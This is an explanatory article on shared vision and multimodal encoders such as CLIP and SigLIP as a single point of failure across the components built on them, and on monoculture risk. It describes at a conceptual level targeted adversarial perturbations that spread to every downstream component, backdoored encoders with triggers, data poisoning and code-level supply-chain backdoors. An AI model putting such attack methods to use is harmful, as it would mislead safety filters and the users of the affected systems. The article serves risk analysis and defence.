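# Shared joint embedding spaces as a single point of failure in modular AI systems

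## How one encoder comes to serve many components

Software that handles photos, text and sound usually converts each file into numbers before working on it, and many features of a product can use the same conversion. A trained neural network called an encoder does the converting. It turns an input, such as an image, a sentence or a recording, into an embedding, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers), commonly several hundred or a few thousand numbers long.

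Embeddings are useful because inputs with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The standard measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a joint embedding space the comparison works across kinds of input. A photo of a dog and the sentence "a photo of a dog" lie close together, although one started as pixels and the other as letters.

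### Contrastive training

The best-known joint space is that of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. At each step they embedded a batch of N pairs and computed the cosine similarity between every image and every caption. Training raised the similarity of the N real pairs and lowered that of the other N² − N combinations. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, which gave about 1.07 billion combinations per step.

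For an image with embedding q, whose own caption has the embedding k⁺, the quantity that training minimises is

L = −log [ exp(q · k⁺ / τ) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / τ) ].

The sum runs over all captions in the batch. The vectors have length 1, so the dot product is the cosine similarity, and τ (the "temperature") controls how heavily the closest wrong captions count. A corresponding term compares each caption with all the images. Training uses no list of categories, and the image encoder learns to separate dogs from wolves because people caption them differently.

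An engineer can then build a classifier with very little work by writing one phrase per category, embedding the phrases, and assigning each image to the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because the system isn't trained on labelled examples of the categories. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, Radford and colleagues used this method to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a conventional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which that network was trained.

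SigLIP, a later encoder family from Google, keeps CLIP's set-up but changes the loss. CLIP's loss normalises scores across the whole batch twice. SigLIP's sigmoid loss scores each pair separately, which takes less computation, and the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason many later models adopted it.

*ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) extended the joint space to six kinds of input: images (with video), text, sound, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. No large dataset contains all six together, so the team, at Meta, paired each of the other inputs with images. They froze the image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and trained new encoders for the other four inputs, so that a sound lands near the video frames it came with and a thermal image near the matching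 photo. Sounds also land near matching text, although the team trained on no pairs of sounds and captions. On ESC, a test with 50 classes of sound, ImageBind chose the right class name for 66.9% of recordings, compared with 68.6% for AudioCLIP, an earlier model trained on sound paired with text. All the newer encoders depend on OpenCLIP's image encoder, because they were trained to match positions it had already fixed.

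### Five components on one encoder

A product that builds several features on an encoder has a simple form. Write f for the encoder, x for the input and g_1, g_2 and so on for the components, meaning any parts of the system that work on the encoder's output. Component i then produces

y_i = g_i(f(x)).

In the simplest case, the encoder f is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while engineers build each component g_i. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) describes many machine-learning pipelines as having these two stages and attributes this to the expense of training an encoder. Developers instead take a pretrained one, open or commercial, and work on its embeddings.

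The engineers of a photo-sharing platform might download a public CLIP-type encoder f, freeze it and build five components on it. When a user uploads a photo, f runs once.

| Component | What it takes from f | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classifier (g_1) | Summary vector | Tags the photo with the category name whose embedding is nearest |
| Search index (g_2) | Summary vector | Stores the vector and returns the photos nearest to a user's query |
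| Image generator (g_3) | Summary vector | Produces new pictures on the same theme, with the vector as its instruction |
| Safety filter (g_4) | Summary vector | Blocks the photo if it lies too close to the embedding of an unwanted concept |
| Visual assistant (g_5) | Usually patch-level features | Answers questions about the photo through a language model |

The classifier, the index and the filter each compute a cosine similarity and then make a comparison, so all their ability to interpret images comes from f. The generator is a large trained network, but it too depends on the information in the vector. A generator's decoder can even work with embeddings it was not designed for. Girdhar and colleagues produced pictures from sounds by feeding their sound embeddings to a decoder built for CLIP embeddings, taken from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2.

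Most current image encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares, called patches, and output one vector for each. CLIP's version adds a summary vector for the whole image, and *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) points out that CLIP's training aligns this summary, not the patch vectors, with language. The summary is enough to label a photo "beach", but an assistant's language model needs the patch vectors to read a sign at the edge of the beach. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a small security assistant, uses all 729 patch vectors from a SigLIP encoder, each 1,152 numbers long, because screenshots of code and network traffic carry information across the whole frame. Some assistants use the shared embedding instead, such as PandaGPT, which feeds ImageBind embeddings to a language model and which Zhang and colleagues use in their experiments.

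So f(x) in the formula has to stand for everything the encoder outputs, including patch features. The components share a network but don't all use the same part of its output, so it takes an experiment to find out whether an input that displaces the summary vector also corrupts the patch features.

### The vocabulary of attack

A perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker makes to an input x so that a model misreads the result, x′ = x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed per pixel. Hu and colleagues set ε = 8/255 in all their experiments. Ordinary image files store brightness in each colour channel as a number from 0 to 255, so under this budget a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The maximum change of 8 is about 3% of the range, which people will rarely notice.

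An untargeted attack only has to make the model wrong, so the beach photo's embedding can move anywhere outside the neighbourhood of beaches. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a destination, such as the embedding of the words "wedding cake", and tries to bring f(x′) as close to it as possible. An untargeted attack may be enough to get a forbidden picture past the platform's safety filter, since it can push the picture's embedding away from the unwanted concepts. Placing an advertisement among the search results for "wedding cake" requires a targeted attack.

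A perturbation transfers when it is made on one model, called the surrogate, and succeeds against another model that the attacker did not use. Transfer can be much harder in some situations than in others, so a success rate means little without knowing how the surrogate and target are related. Hu and colleagues explicitly allow the two to share modules, and their targets are more than 20 models for four tasks, all built on CLIP. An attacker who downloads the platform's own f knows most of every pipeline on it and lacks only the g_i. If the platform has trained its copy of f further, the attacker has an earlier version of the real encoder. If the platform runs an unrelated encoder, the attacker can only guess how it will respond to the perturbation.

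### Single point of failure and monoculture

A single point of failure is a part whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. On the platform, f is a single point of failure if one badly embedded photo misleads all five components together, which is the main argument against sharing it. A monoculture exists when many systems or decision-makers rely on the same model. Both can produce what safety engineers call common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once from one shared cause, but they do so at different scales, and different people are in a position to act.

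A firm that trains its own encoder, keeps the weights secret and runs five components on it has a single point of failure but no monoculture. If a thousand firms each download the same public encoder and use it only for search, they form a monoculture. Each firm has only one component at risk, but one perturbed image could mislead all thousand search engines. The first firm can reduce its risk on its own by adding a second encoder. No single firm can end the monoculture, although the encoder's publisher could help all of them at once by releasing a version hardened through adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on perturbed inputs. The photo-sharing platform has both problems, because its encoder is public and everything it runs uses that encoder.

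### How common sharing is in 2026

The best evidence on practice comes from developers' technical reports, which cover open models far better than closed ones. CLIP spread early and widely, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) lists classification, image retrieval, captioning and the guidance of text-to-image models among its uses. The paper also notes that the original CLIP was used to filter LAION, a public dataset on which others trained open versions of CLIP, so even encoders with separate weights can be influenced by the original. LLaVA set the pattern for assistants in 2023. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes it as a pretrained vision encoder, such as CLIP, joined to the language model Vicuna.

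SigLIP has since replaced CLIP in many systems. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders inside otherwise similar assistants. Versions of SigLIP 2 take the first six places, the best with an average score of 54.97, while OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 comes 25th with 49.76. Developers who choose the top encoder in such a ranking will all choose the same one. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) uses a SigLIP 2 encoder of roughly 400 million parameters, a size it treats as representative of recent advanced assistants.

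Developers then handle the encoder in different ways, which affects how much an attacker learns from the public copy. Some keep it frozen. Google's Gemma 3 uses a 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder that stayed fixed throughout the language model's training, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026). Small teams often freeze the encoder because of hardware limits. The VectraYX developers report that freezing halves the memory for intermediate results on their two graphics processors. *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* (2026) describes a research system for spatial questions that also keeps SigLIP frozen while its other parts train.

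Other developers start from the public weights and train them further. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team started from the official SigLIP 2 checkpoints and continued training on images of varying resolution. Moonshot AI did much the same for Kimi-VL, starting from an earlier SigLIP, according to *VTCBench* (2025). InternVL3 uses an encoder from a different line, InternViT, which its developers adapted by training it jointly with the rest of the model.

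Developers have moved both toward and away from shared encoders. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) traces how the Qwen team trained a vision encoder from scratch for Qwen2.5-VL, then replaced it with SigLIP 2 in the next version. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026), four of the five Gemma 4 models have frozen vision encoders of 150 or 550 million parameters, but the 12-billion-parameter model has none. Instead, a single matrix of 35 million parameters projects raw image patches straight into the language model. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes this model and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open-weight models to handle text, sound and images together without encoders.

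Encoders with the same dimensions may not share weights. The larger Gemma 4 encoder has 27 layers and a width of 1,152, the same as the SigLIP 2 encoder in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, and *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) gives 27 layers and about 0.4 billion parameters for MoonViT-V2, the encoder of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Gemma Team does not disclose how it pretrained its encoders. Kimi-VL's encoder descends from SigLIP, but that does not establish where Kimi K3's encoder came from.

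Components can also end up sharing an encoder without anyone planning it. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) presents an open Google model that embeds text, images, sound and video in one space. Its audio encoder is bit-identical to the one in the two smallest Gemma 4 models. A company that used EmbeddingGemma 2 for search and one of those Gemma models as its assistant would be running both products on the same audio encoder, perhaps without knowing it. The vision encoder also comes from Gemma 4, but the team trained it further because that raised the score on a broad multimodal benchmark from 48.18 to 52.27. The team notes that developers of assistants often freeze their encoders, and that experiments on whether freezing helps or hurts assistants have given mixed results.

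Little is documented about commercial embedding services. Schechter Vera and colleagues report that EmbeddingGemma 2 learned from Google's Gemini Embedding 2. They group Gemini Embedding 2 with embedding models that developers adapted from multimodal language models, a different design from CLIP's pair of encoders. Zhang and colleagues call Amazon's Titan embedding proprietary and completely opaque, so a customer cannot tell whether it shares an ancestor with a public encoder. Image generators are hardly better documented. The DALL-E 2 decoder took CLIP embeddings directly, but that design dates from 2022 and is a poor guide to what companies sell now.

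The photo-sharing platform, with five components on one unmodified encoder, is therefore the extreme case. A version built from open parts in 2026 might well use a frozen SigLIP 2 for the classifier, the index and the filter, and Qwen3-VL as the assistant. Qwen3-VL's encoder began as SigLIP 2 but has since changed, and only testing can show how much the two now differ.

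## The case that a shared encoder concentrates risk

The best-known warning about shared models is *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), published the year CLIP was released. It introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The term covers more than encoders, but the paper gives CLIP as an example. It describes the recent history of AI as one of growing homogenisation, in which developers increasingly build very different applications in the same way. From the 1990s, many applications shared a learning algorithm, such as logistic regression. With deep learning, from about 2010, they also shared a network architecture. With foundation models, they share the trained model itself, and therefore its mistakes.

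Bommasani and colleagues saw a benefit in building many applications on one foundation model, since an improvement to the model can reach all of them at once. Defects spread the same way. They worried most that many of the model's abilities emerge in training without being designed, so its makers can't list its flaws in advance. They called heavy reliance on such models "risky business".

An attacker can exploit a shared encoder with visible text, without making hidden changes to an image. CLIP classified an apple with the word "iPod" stuck to it as an iPod, because its features respond to written words as well as to objects. A face recognition system built on those features is also sensitive to text, even though its task is purely visual, so a person might evade it by wearing clothes with words printed on them.

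On security, they compared a foundation model to an operating system, because so much software depends on the model that it is a prime target and may become a single point of failure. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) makes the same comparison and concludes more strongly that a security or privacy issue in such a model "leads to a single point of failure for the AI ecosystem". The paper uses "foundation model" and "encoder" interchangeably, so the claim applies directly to encoders. Its ten problems go beyond misread images. Six concern confidentiality, such as the theft of an encoder's parameters, and one concerns availability. An attacker might craft an input that makes the encoder run slowly, which would delay every component waiting for the embedding.

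### Why a component cannot correct a misplaced embedding

A short derivation shows why a fault in the encoder reaches the components. Take a photo x, its altered version x′ = x + δ, and a target t, which is whatever the attacker wants the photo mistaken for. The target can be another photo or a phrase such as "wedding cake". Suppose the attacker has brought the two embeddings within a distance η of each other:

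‖f(x′) − f(t)‖ ≤ η.

Suppose also that component g_i has limited sensitivity, so that moving its input by one unit of distance moves its output by at most L_i. (Mathematicians call L_i a Lipschitz constant.) Then

‖g_i(f(x′)) − g_i(f(t))‖ ≤ L_i · ‖f(x′) − f(t)‖ ≤ L_i · η.

Whatever the original photo x shows, component i's output for the altered version lies within L_i · η of its output for the target. η is the same for all five components, so if it is small enough, they all treat an altered beach photo as a wedding cake.

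In the zero-shot classifier, for example, each category's score is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, so L_i = 1 for each score. For such vectors, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so a similarity of 0.996 corresponds to a distance of about 0.09. Each category's score for the altered photo is therefore within 0.09 of its score for the target. If "wedding cake" beats the next category by 0.2 on the target, it can lose at most 0.18 of that lead, so the beach photo is certain to be tagged "wedding cake".

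A safety filter turns a score into a yes or no. The bound applies to the score, but the decision is guaranteed to match the decision on the target only if the target's score is more than η from the threshold. Generators and assistants are deep networks, so their L_i may be so large that the bound guarantees little unless η is tiny. If the two embeddings are identical, however, sensitivity does not matter, because any fixed function gives the same output for the same input.

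There is some reason to expect a small η. Zhang and colleagues found that a real photo and its caption lie only moderately close together in a joint space, while a perturbed input could lie much closer to its target. Components must accept the looser natural matches to work at all, so they will also accept the forged ones. In a search for the exact phrase the attacker targeted, the altered beach photo could rank above photos of real wedding cakes.

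### What an attacker gains

Training a component better on clean embeddings doesn't solve the problem. If the platform's engineers added a million labelled photos to the classifier's training, it would interpret correct embeddings more accurately, but it would still return "wedding cake" for a photo of something else whose embedding matched a wedding cake's. Engineers generally want a low L_i because it makes a component less sensitive to noise, but by the inequality, a low L_i also makes the component follow the false embedding more closely. A component could in principle detect that a photo's embedding is suspiciously close to a phrase's, but ordinary training for tagging or search doesn't teach it to do so.

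Components that haven't been built yet are also exposed, because the attacker computes δ from f and t without using any g_i. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the result as a "wholesale compromise of current and future tasks". Their example is an accessibility application that turns images into spoken descriptions. An attacker can choose any text as the target and use an image to mislead the application, even though it doesn't accept text.

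The beach photo could keep causing errors on the photo-sharing platform for years after its upload, because the search index stores its vector. If the engineers later build automatic albums from stored vectors, the photo will be grouped with wedding photos, even though its maker knew nothing about the album feature.

A shared encoder also lets the attacker gain more from the same work. Suppose finding δ takes effort C and misleading component i is worth v_i to the attacker. With a shared encoder, the attacker does the work once and may gain v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4 + v_5, whereas with five unrelated encoders the attacker has to repeat the work for each or find one perturbation that works on all of them. An attack that would take too much effort to justify against any single component can then be worthwhile.

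A public encoder reduces C as well. The attack that Hu and colleagues designed needs only a public CLIP encoder, with no queries to the target system, no labelled examples and no model trained for the target's task. They conclude that pretraining gives the models built on it "shared adversarial vulnerabilities", and that developers who use foundation models are trading some safety for usefulness. Bommasani and colleagues argue that building on a public model also makes an application easier to steal, because a thief has to reconstruct only what its developer added, which may be a single layer.

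### Where the derivation stops

The bound assumes that a component receives only the embedding. It doesn't hold for a filter that also examines the raw pixels, the caption or the uploader's history, or for a component that runs its own retrained copy of f. For an assistant that uses patch features, it holds only if both those features and the summary vector end up close to the target's. The argument is stronger against platforms that are closer to the simple two-stage design.

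The bound also covers only targeted attacks. An untargeted attack has no t, and the corresponding inequality,

‖g_i(f(x′)) − g_i(f(x))‖ ≤ L_i · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖,

limits how far the component's output can move from its answer on the original photo. It gives no minimum. If an embedding slides from "beach" to "desert", the classifier gets the tag wrong, but a filter for violent images still gives the right answer.

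Hu and colleagues designed their untargeted attack for an attacker who doesn't know the task and so can't know which part of an image matters to it. The attack turns the features of every patch away from their correct direction in all the encoder's main layers, which leaves any component less to rely on. It degraded models for all four tasks they tried, but their evidence is experimental, whereas there is a proof for the targeted case.

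### Five components and one cause of failure

Even without an attacker, sharing an encoder changes which failures happen together. Suppose each of the platform's five components fails on 5% of photos. In one version, every failure comes from the shared encoder, so all five components fail together. In the other, the components fail independently. The expected number of failures per photo is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 in both versions, but the shared encoder concentrates them on fewer photos.

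| Outcome for one photo | Shared failure | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| No component fails | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| At least one fails | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| All five fail | 0.05 | 0.0000003 |
| Expected number of failures | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last column comes from 0.95⁵ for no failures, 1 − 0.95⁵ for at least one and 0.05⁵ for all five. Over a million photos, the shared version fails completely on about 50,000 and works perfectly on the rest. The independent version has at least one failure on about 226,000, but fails completely on only one photo in 3.2 million.

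Sharing therefore makes total failure far more common and partial failure rarer, and whether that is better depends on what causes harm. If errors only annoy users, as a wrong tag or an irrelevant search result would, the shared version annoys fewer people, though each of them sees more errors. If serious harm requires several components to fail together, the shared version is much worse. For example, a forbidden photo might pass the filter and then appear in the results of an innocent search. Bommasani and colleagues warned of this kind of case, in which one model built into several "critical functions or failsafes" could make them fail together.

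Few real systems match either column, but a small shared cause can make total failure a realistic prospect. Suppose the encoder causes a tenth of each component's failures and the rest are independent. All five components then fail together with a probability of about 0.005, roughly 16,000 times the independent figure. The probability of at least one failure is still 0.21, almost as high as with fully independent components.

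These probabilities apply to photos drawn at random from ordinary uploads, but an attacker chooses the photo. Even if an encoder misreads only one ordinary photo in a billion, an attacker who has its weights can search for a perturbation that fools it, test the result on their own copy and upload the photo only if it works. The chance that the encoder misreads the uploaded photo is then close to 1. The advantage of sharing shown in the table, a lower rate of partial failure, offers no protection against this attacker.

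Separate encoders don't guarantee the figure of 0.05⁵ against an attacker either, because encoders that make independent mistakes on ordinary photos may still make the same mistake on a deliberately altered one. An attacker who only wants to get past the safety filter can also target the filter's encoder, whether or not other components use it. The particular danger of sharing is that an input that fools the filter may also fool the other four components.

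Attackers have many opportunities to supply inputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that personal assistants process emails and messages, and that recommender systems work on databases of content from many users. On a photo-sharing platform, almost all the files come from strangers.

### Encoders that arrive compromised

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the encoder f before the platform's engineers download it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular small pattern. The attacks in *Adversarial Illusions* did not modify the encoder.

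*BadEncoder* (2021) was an early demonstration of tampering with an image encoder. The tampered encoder gave any image containing the trigger nearly the same vector as a reference image of the attacker's choice. Classifiers built on that encoder put triggered images in the reference image's class. In terms of the inequality, the attacker has built a small η into the encoder, and one trigger replaces a separate search for each photo. In one comparison, the same trigger produced the attacker's class only 10.38% of the time with an untampered encoder.

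The classifiers kept their accuracy on ordinary images, both for the task under attack and for others, so checking accuracy before adopting the encoder would not reveal the backdoor. Jia and colleagues also report that one encoder can contain several backdoors, and that existing defences, designed for classifiers, were not enough to stop the attack.

*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) distinguishes tampering with the encoder from poisoning its training data. Attackers can poison the data without access to the developer's computers, because large training sets come from the web and attackers can publish there. Bommasani and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Terzis in which a targeted attack on a CLIP-style model required changing as few as two of 3 million training examples. Developers who train separate encoders on the same poisoned dataset could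 end up with the same hidden flaw, even though their encoders share no weights.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) extends the problem to visual assistants. It presents BadVision, a method for planting a backdoor in the vision encoder. The backdoor made assistants built on the encoder describe things that were not in the picture. The attacker didn't need to change the language model, which is much larger than the encoder in most assistants.

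Checking an encoder's weights and training data may not be enough either. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) hid logic in the code that defines the model, which developers download along with the weights. The logic did nothing until a trigger appeared in the text input. They tested the attack on several model families, including CLIP, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, and it affected question answering, image generation and retrieval. The attacker needed no access to the downstream company's data, servers or prompts. Briglia and colleagues recommend auditing the code distributed with a model as well as its weights.

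This attacker needs much more access than someone uploading a photo, and must either be the model's provider or be able to tamper with its release. Briglia and colleagues argue that this is realistic, citing a recent supply-chain attack on LiteLLM, a software library for connecting to language models. That incident is evidence that attackers target widely used AI software, but we can't infer from it how often anyone tampers with encoders. The encoder attacks described above were all demonstrations by researchers.

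As one precaution, Jia and colleagues suggest taking encoders only from trusted sources. This is sensible advice for each firm and probably makes a backdoor less likely. But if every firm chooses the same trusted publisher, a compromise of that publisher reaches all of them.

### Warnings about whole industries

Firms have strong reasons to keep choosing the same models. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) notes that foundation models cost so much to train that they must be reused to justify the expense. The paper focuses on outcome homogenisation, in which the same people receive bad results from many different systems. If an encoder handles someone's face badly, that person could have trouble with every service built on it, even without an attacker.

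*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) treats the wider risk as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and argues that regulators must step in because the market will not address it. In the case of encoders, a firm that adopts the most popular one gets the full benefit of its quality but bears only a small part of the harm if thousands of firms fail together.

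The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is the closest thing to an official position. It is part of a series that independent experts write under a mandate from world leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. In a section on market concentration and single points of failure, it mainly warns that a flaw in one dominant model could cause simultaneous failures across several industries, for instance by exposing many banks and government agencies to the same cyberattack.

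*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that widespread reliance on a few models "creates single points of failure" in healthcare, finance and education, although it has a narrower scope than the previous edition and no separate section on the subject. It notes that repairs are difficult after deployment because they disrupt operations. It also warns that models that look independent may share vulnerabilities, since separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the same concern about AI agents that run on a few similar models, and adds that overlapping training data could make the problem worse.

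These warnings concern general-purpose models that serve whole industries, so they support the worry about monoculture more directly than the worry about five components in one product. They also include few measurements. The 2025 edition reports that there are no established methods for modelling the impact of a single point of failure in AI, because it is hard to predict how failures spread through society. The risk to the platform's five components is simple to calculate once someone has measured how often they fail together, but nobody has the corresponding figures for an economy.

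## The case that sharing an encoder is worth the risk

The simplest argument for sharing an encoder is that training one is expensive and somebody has to pay for it only once. If pretraining an encoder costs P and building a component on it costs A, five components with their own encoders cost 5(P + A), while five that share one cost P + 5A, a saving of 4P. For CLIP, P included the cost of collecting 400 million captioned images. A public model spreads that cost over many more users. *Picking on the Same Person* reports that people downloaded BERT, an early language model from Google, 24 million times in one month in late 2022.

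The photo-sharing platform's engineers could download five different public encoders and pretrain none of them, so this saving doesn't by itself justify using the same encoder five times in one product. Sharing an encoder also reduces computation and storage. As a rule of thumb, a transformer performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each patch, so an encoder with 400 million parameters and 729 patches performs roughly 0.6 trillion operations per photo. Five such encoders would perform about 3 trillion. A vector of 1,152 numbers at two bytes each takes 2.3 kilobytes, so the vectors for a billion photos take 2.3 terabytes with one encoder and 11.5 terabytes with five.

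Each component also needs less labelled data. A yes-or-no classifier that takes a weighted sum of those 1,152 numbers has 1,153 adjustable values, compared with 400 million in the encoder. Engineers can therefore usually train it on far fewer labelled photos than a whole network would need, and zero-shot classification needs none. This helps most with rare categories, for which a platform may have only a few hundred examples.

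The platform can use the same stored vectors to search photos, find near-duplicates and group photos into albums. If it bans a new kind of picture, its engineers can embed a phrase describing it and compare the result with every stored vector, without opening the photos again. Vectors from separately trained encoders can't be compared this way, even if they have the same number of dimensions, because nothing in training makes a given direction mean the same thing in both spaces.

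Adding new kinds of input also takes little work. Six kinds of input form 15 pairs, but Girdhar and colleagues needed data for only the five that include images. The platform could add sound clips by training one audio encoder to match f, and the existing classifier, index and filter could accept its output without retraining. Engineers would still have to check the filter's threshold, since sounds may lie closer to phrases, or farther from them, than photos do.

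Finally, components that share an encoder tend to be right or wrong on the same inputs, which is why, in the earlier calculation, sharing left more photos without any error. If the classifier and the search engine used different encoders, a user might see a photo tagged "otter" and then fail to find it by searching for "otter".

### One part to guard

Computer security experts have debated a similar choice for years. In 2007 the US Air Force planned to run virtually the same operating system and applications on all new desktop workstations, and critics feared that a single attack would then work on every machine. A workshop of specialists advised the Air Force to go ahead, as Schneider (2008) reported in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. Birman and Schneider (2009) then argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that the usual warning about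 software monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads".

The workshop report sorts attacks by who introduced the weakness. The last column of this table adds the nearest equivalent on the photo-sharing platform.

| Type of attack | Who introduces the weakness | Effect of uniform software | Equivalent on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The person who installs or sets up the software | Fewer weaknesses, because experts can set up one version carefully | Wrong image resizing, an outdated model file, unaudited code |
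| Technology | The software's developer | One attack works everywhere | A perturbation that makes f misread a photo |
| Trust | The designer of the network | Fewer different ways in | A misled component passing false information to another |

The main argument for uniformity concerns configuration. The participants believed that configuration errors were the main source of weakness at the time, although they had no data to confirm it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) also argued that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert administrators.

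Each encoder comes with its own image preparation, model files and code, so engineers who have to audit five will probably audit each less carefully. Using encoders from five publishers also gives an attacker five chances to plant a backdoor. If each encoder has an independent 1% chance of arriving compromised, the chance that the platform receives at least one bad encoder is 4.9% with five and 1% with one. However, a compromised shared encoder would affect every component.

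Trust attacks are a weaker argument for sharing. Machines on an internal network often trust one another, so an attacker who takes over one can use it to reach the rest, and a mixture of machines gives the attacker more weaknesses to choose from. As Schneier notes, a network's security is mostly that of its weakest component. The platform has this problem if misleading any one component is enough to cause harm. An attacker with a 30% chance against each of five independent encoders would have an 83% chance of fooling at least one. But a misled classifier only produces a false tag, which doesn't help the attacker reach the filter unless the filter relies on tags.

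Perturbations are a kind of technology attack, and the workshop agreed with the critics that a monoculture is especially vulnerable to these. Schneider also reports that attackers would turn to them once the configuration errors were gone. The proposed remedy was artificial diversity. Windows Vista, for example, randomised where the operating system was stored in memory, so an attack that relied on a fixed location would fail on most machines even though they all ran the same program. The protection is only probabilistic, and a failed attack usually crashes the program, so the attacker can still cause an outage.

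That remedy doesn't work for encoders. A memory attack depends on how a program is laid out, but a perturbation depends on the function the encoder computes. Suppose every firm secretly rotated its embedding space with its own matrix R and trained its components on Rf(x). Rotation preserves distances, so

‖Rf(x′) − Rf(t)‖ = ‖f(x′) − f(t)‖ ≤ η,

and the altered photo stays exactly as close to the attacker's target as before. Any disguise that leaves the encoder's behaviour unchanged also leaves its mistakes unchanged. Firms would have to change the behaviour itself, for instance by further training, and risk worse results on ordinary photos. Birman and Schneider recommend a monoculture together with automated diversity, so their conclusion can't simply be applied to a thousand identical encoders.

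Uniformity makes it easier to share warnings. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that many copies of the same application watch for flaws and attacks and notify one another. Firms that use the same encoder could similarly exchange perturbed images, and a photo that fooled one firm's copy would be directly relevant to all the others. Within the platform, a single detector placed after f could screen inputs for all five components.

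A shared encoder may also make faults easier to diagnose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) suggest that discrimination in hiring might be easier to detect and eliminate when one algorithm determines the outcomes than when they result from many algorithms and the order in which firms hire, but they don't measure this. On the platform, if the same photo gets a wrong tag, wrong search results and a wrong filter decision, engineers have good reason to suspect f. They then have one encoder to repair, although whether one repair can protect every component needs to be tested. Replacing f would also mean embedding every stored photo again.

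### How a more accurate algorithm can lower overall quality

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even in normal times. Most people who worry about monoculture expect it to do well in normal times and badly only when something unexpected happens. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate according to its ranking. A firm can rank candidates using its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

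Consider the firm that hires second. The first firm has taken the top candidate in ranking σ. If the second firm also uses σ, it gets the runner-up. Suppose it uses an independent and equally accurate ranking π instead. When π and σ have the same candidate at the top, the second firm gets the runner-up in π, who is just as good on average as the runner-up in σ. When they disagree, it gets the top candidate in π. Its average gain from independence is therefore

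E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1{π₁ ≠ σ₁}],

where π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the first and second candidates in π, and the last factor is 1 when the two rankings have different candidates at the top and 0 otherwise. The gain is positive as long as a ranking's first choice is usually better than its second, even when another ranking disagrees.

A more accurate shared algorithm can make up for this loss. At some level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own human evaluator, averaged over hiring first and hiring second. But when the rival hires first, its better choice leaves a weaker pool than a human evaluator's choice would, so the two firms together would hire better people if both used human evaluators. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm does best by adopting it whatever the other does, but together they still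 hire worse people than they would with human evaluators.

The harm from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one hiring example with three candidates, the total value of the people hired was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing makes no difference under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of ranking errors. Under the Mallows model, another standard one, there is always some level of accuracy at which sharing does harm.

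Hedden and Raghavan add that firms' own choices limit the damage. They cite a later result that firms free to choose between shared and independent rankings achieve at least half the best possible total. A firm profits from independent information because it can find good candidates whom its rivals overlook. A firm with an unusual encoder might similarly escape an attack aimed at the popular one, but it would bear any loss of quality every day and benefit only if there were an attack.

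The hiring result doesn't apply directly to five components in one product, because they don't compete. The filter can still check a photo after the classifier tags it. The benefit of an independent second look still applies, since a second filter with different errors could catch forbidden photos that the first one misses. The hiring model also shows why firms might all choose the highest-ranked encoder even if they would do better as a group with some variety.

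### Do models with a common origin fail together?

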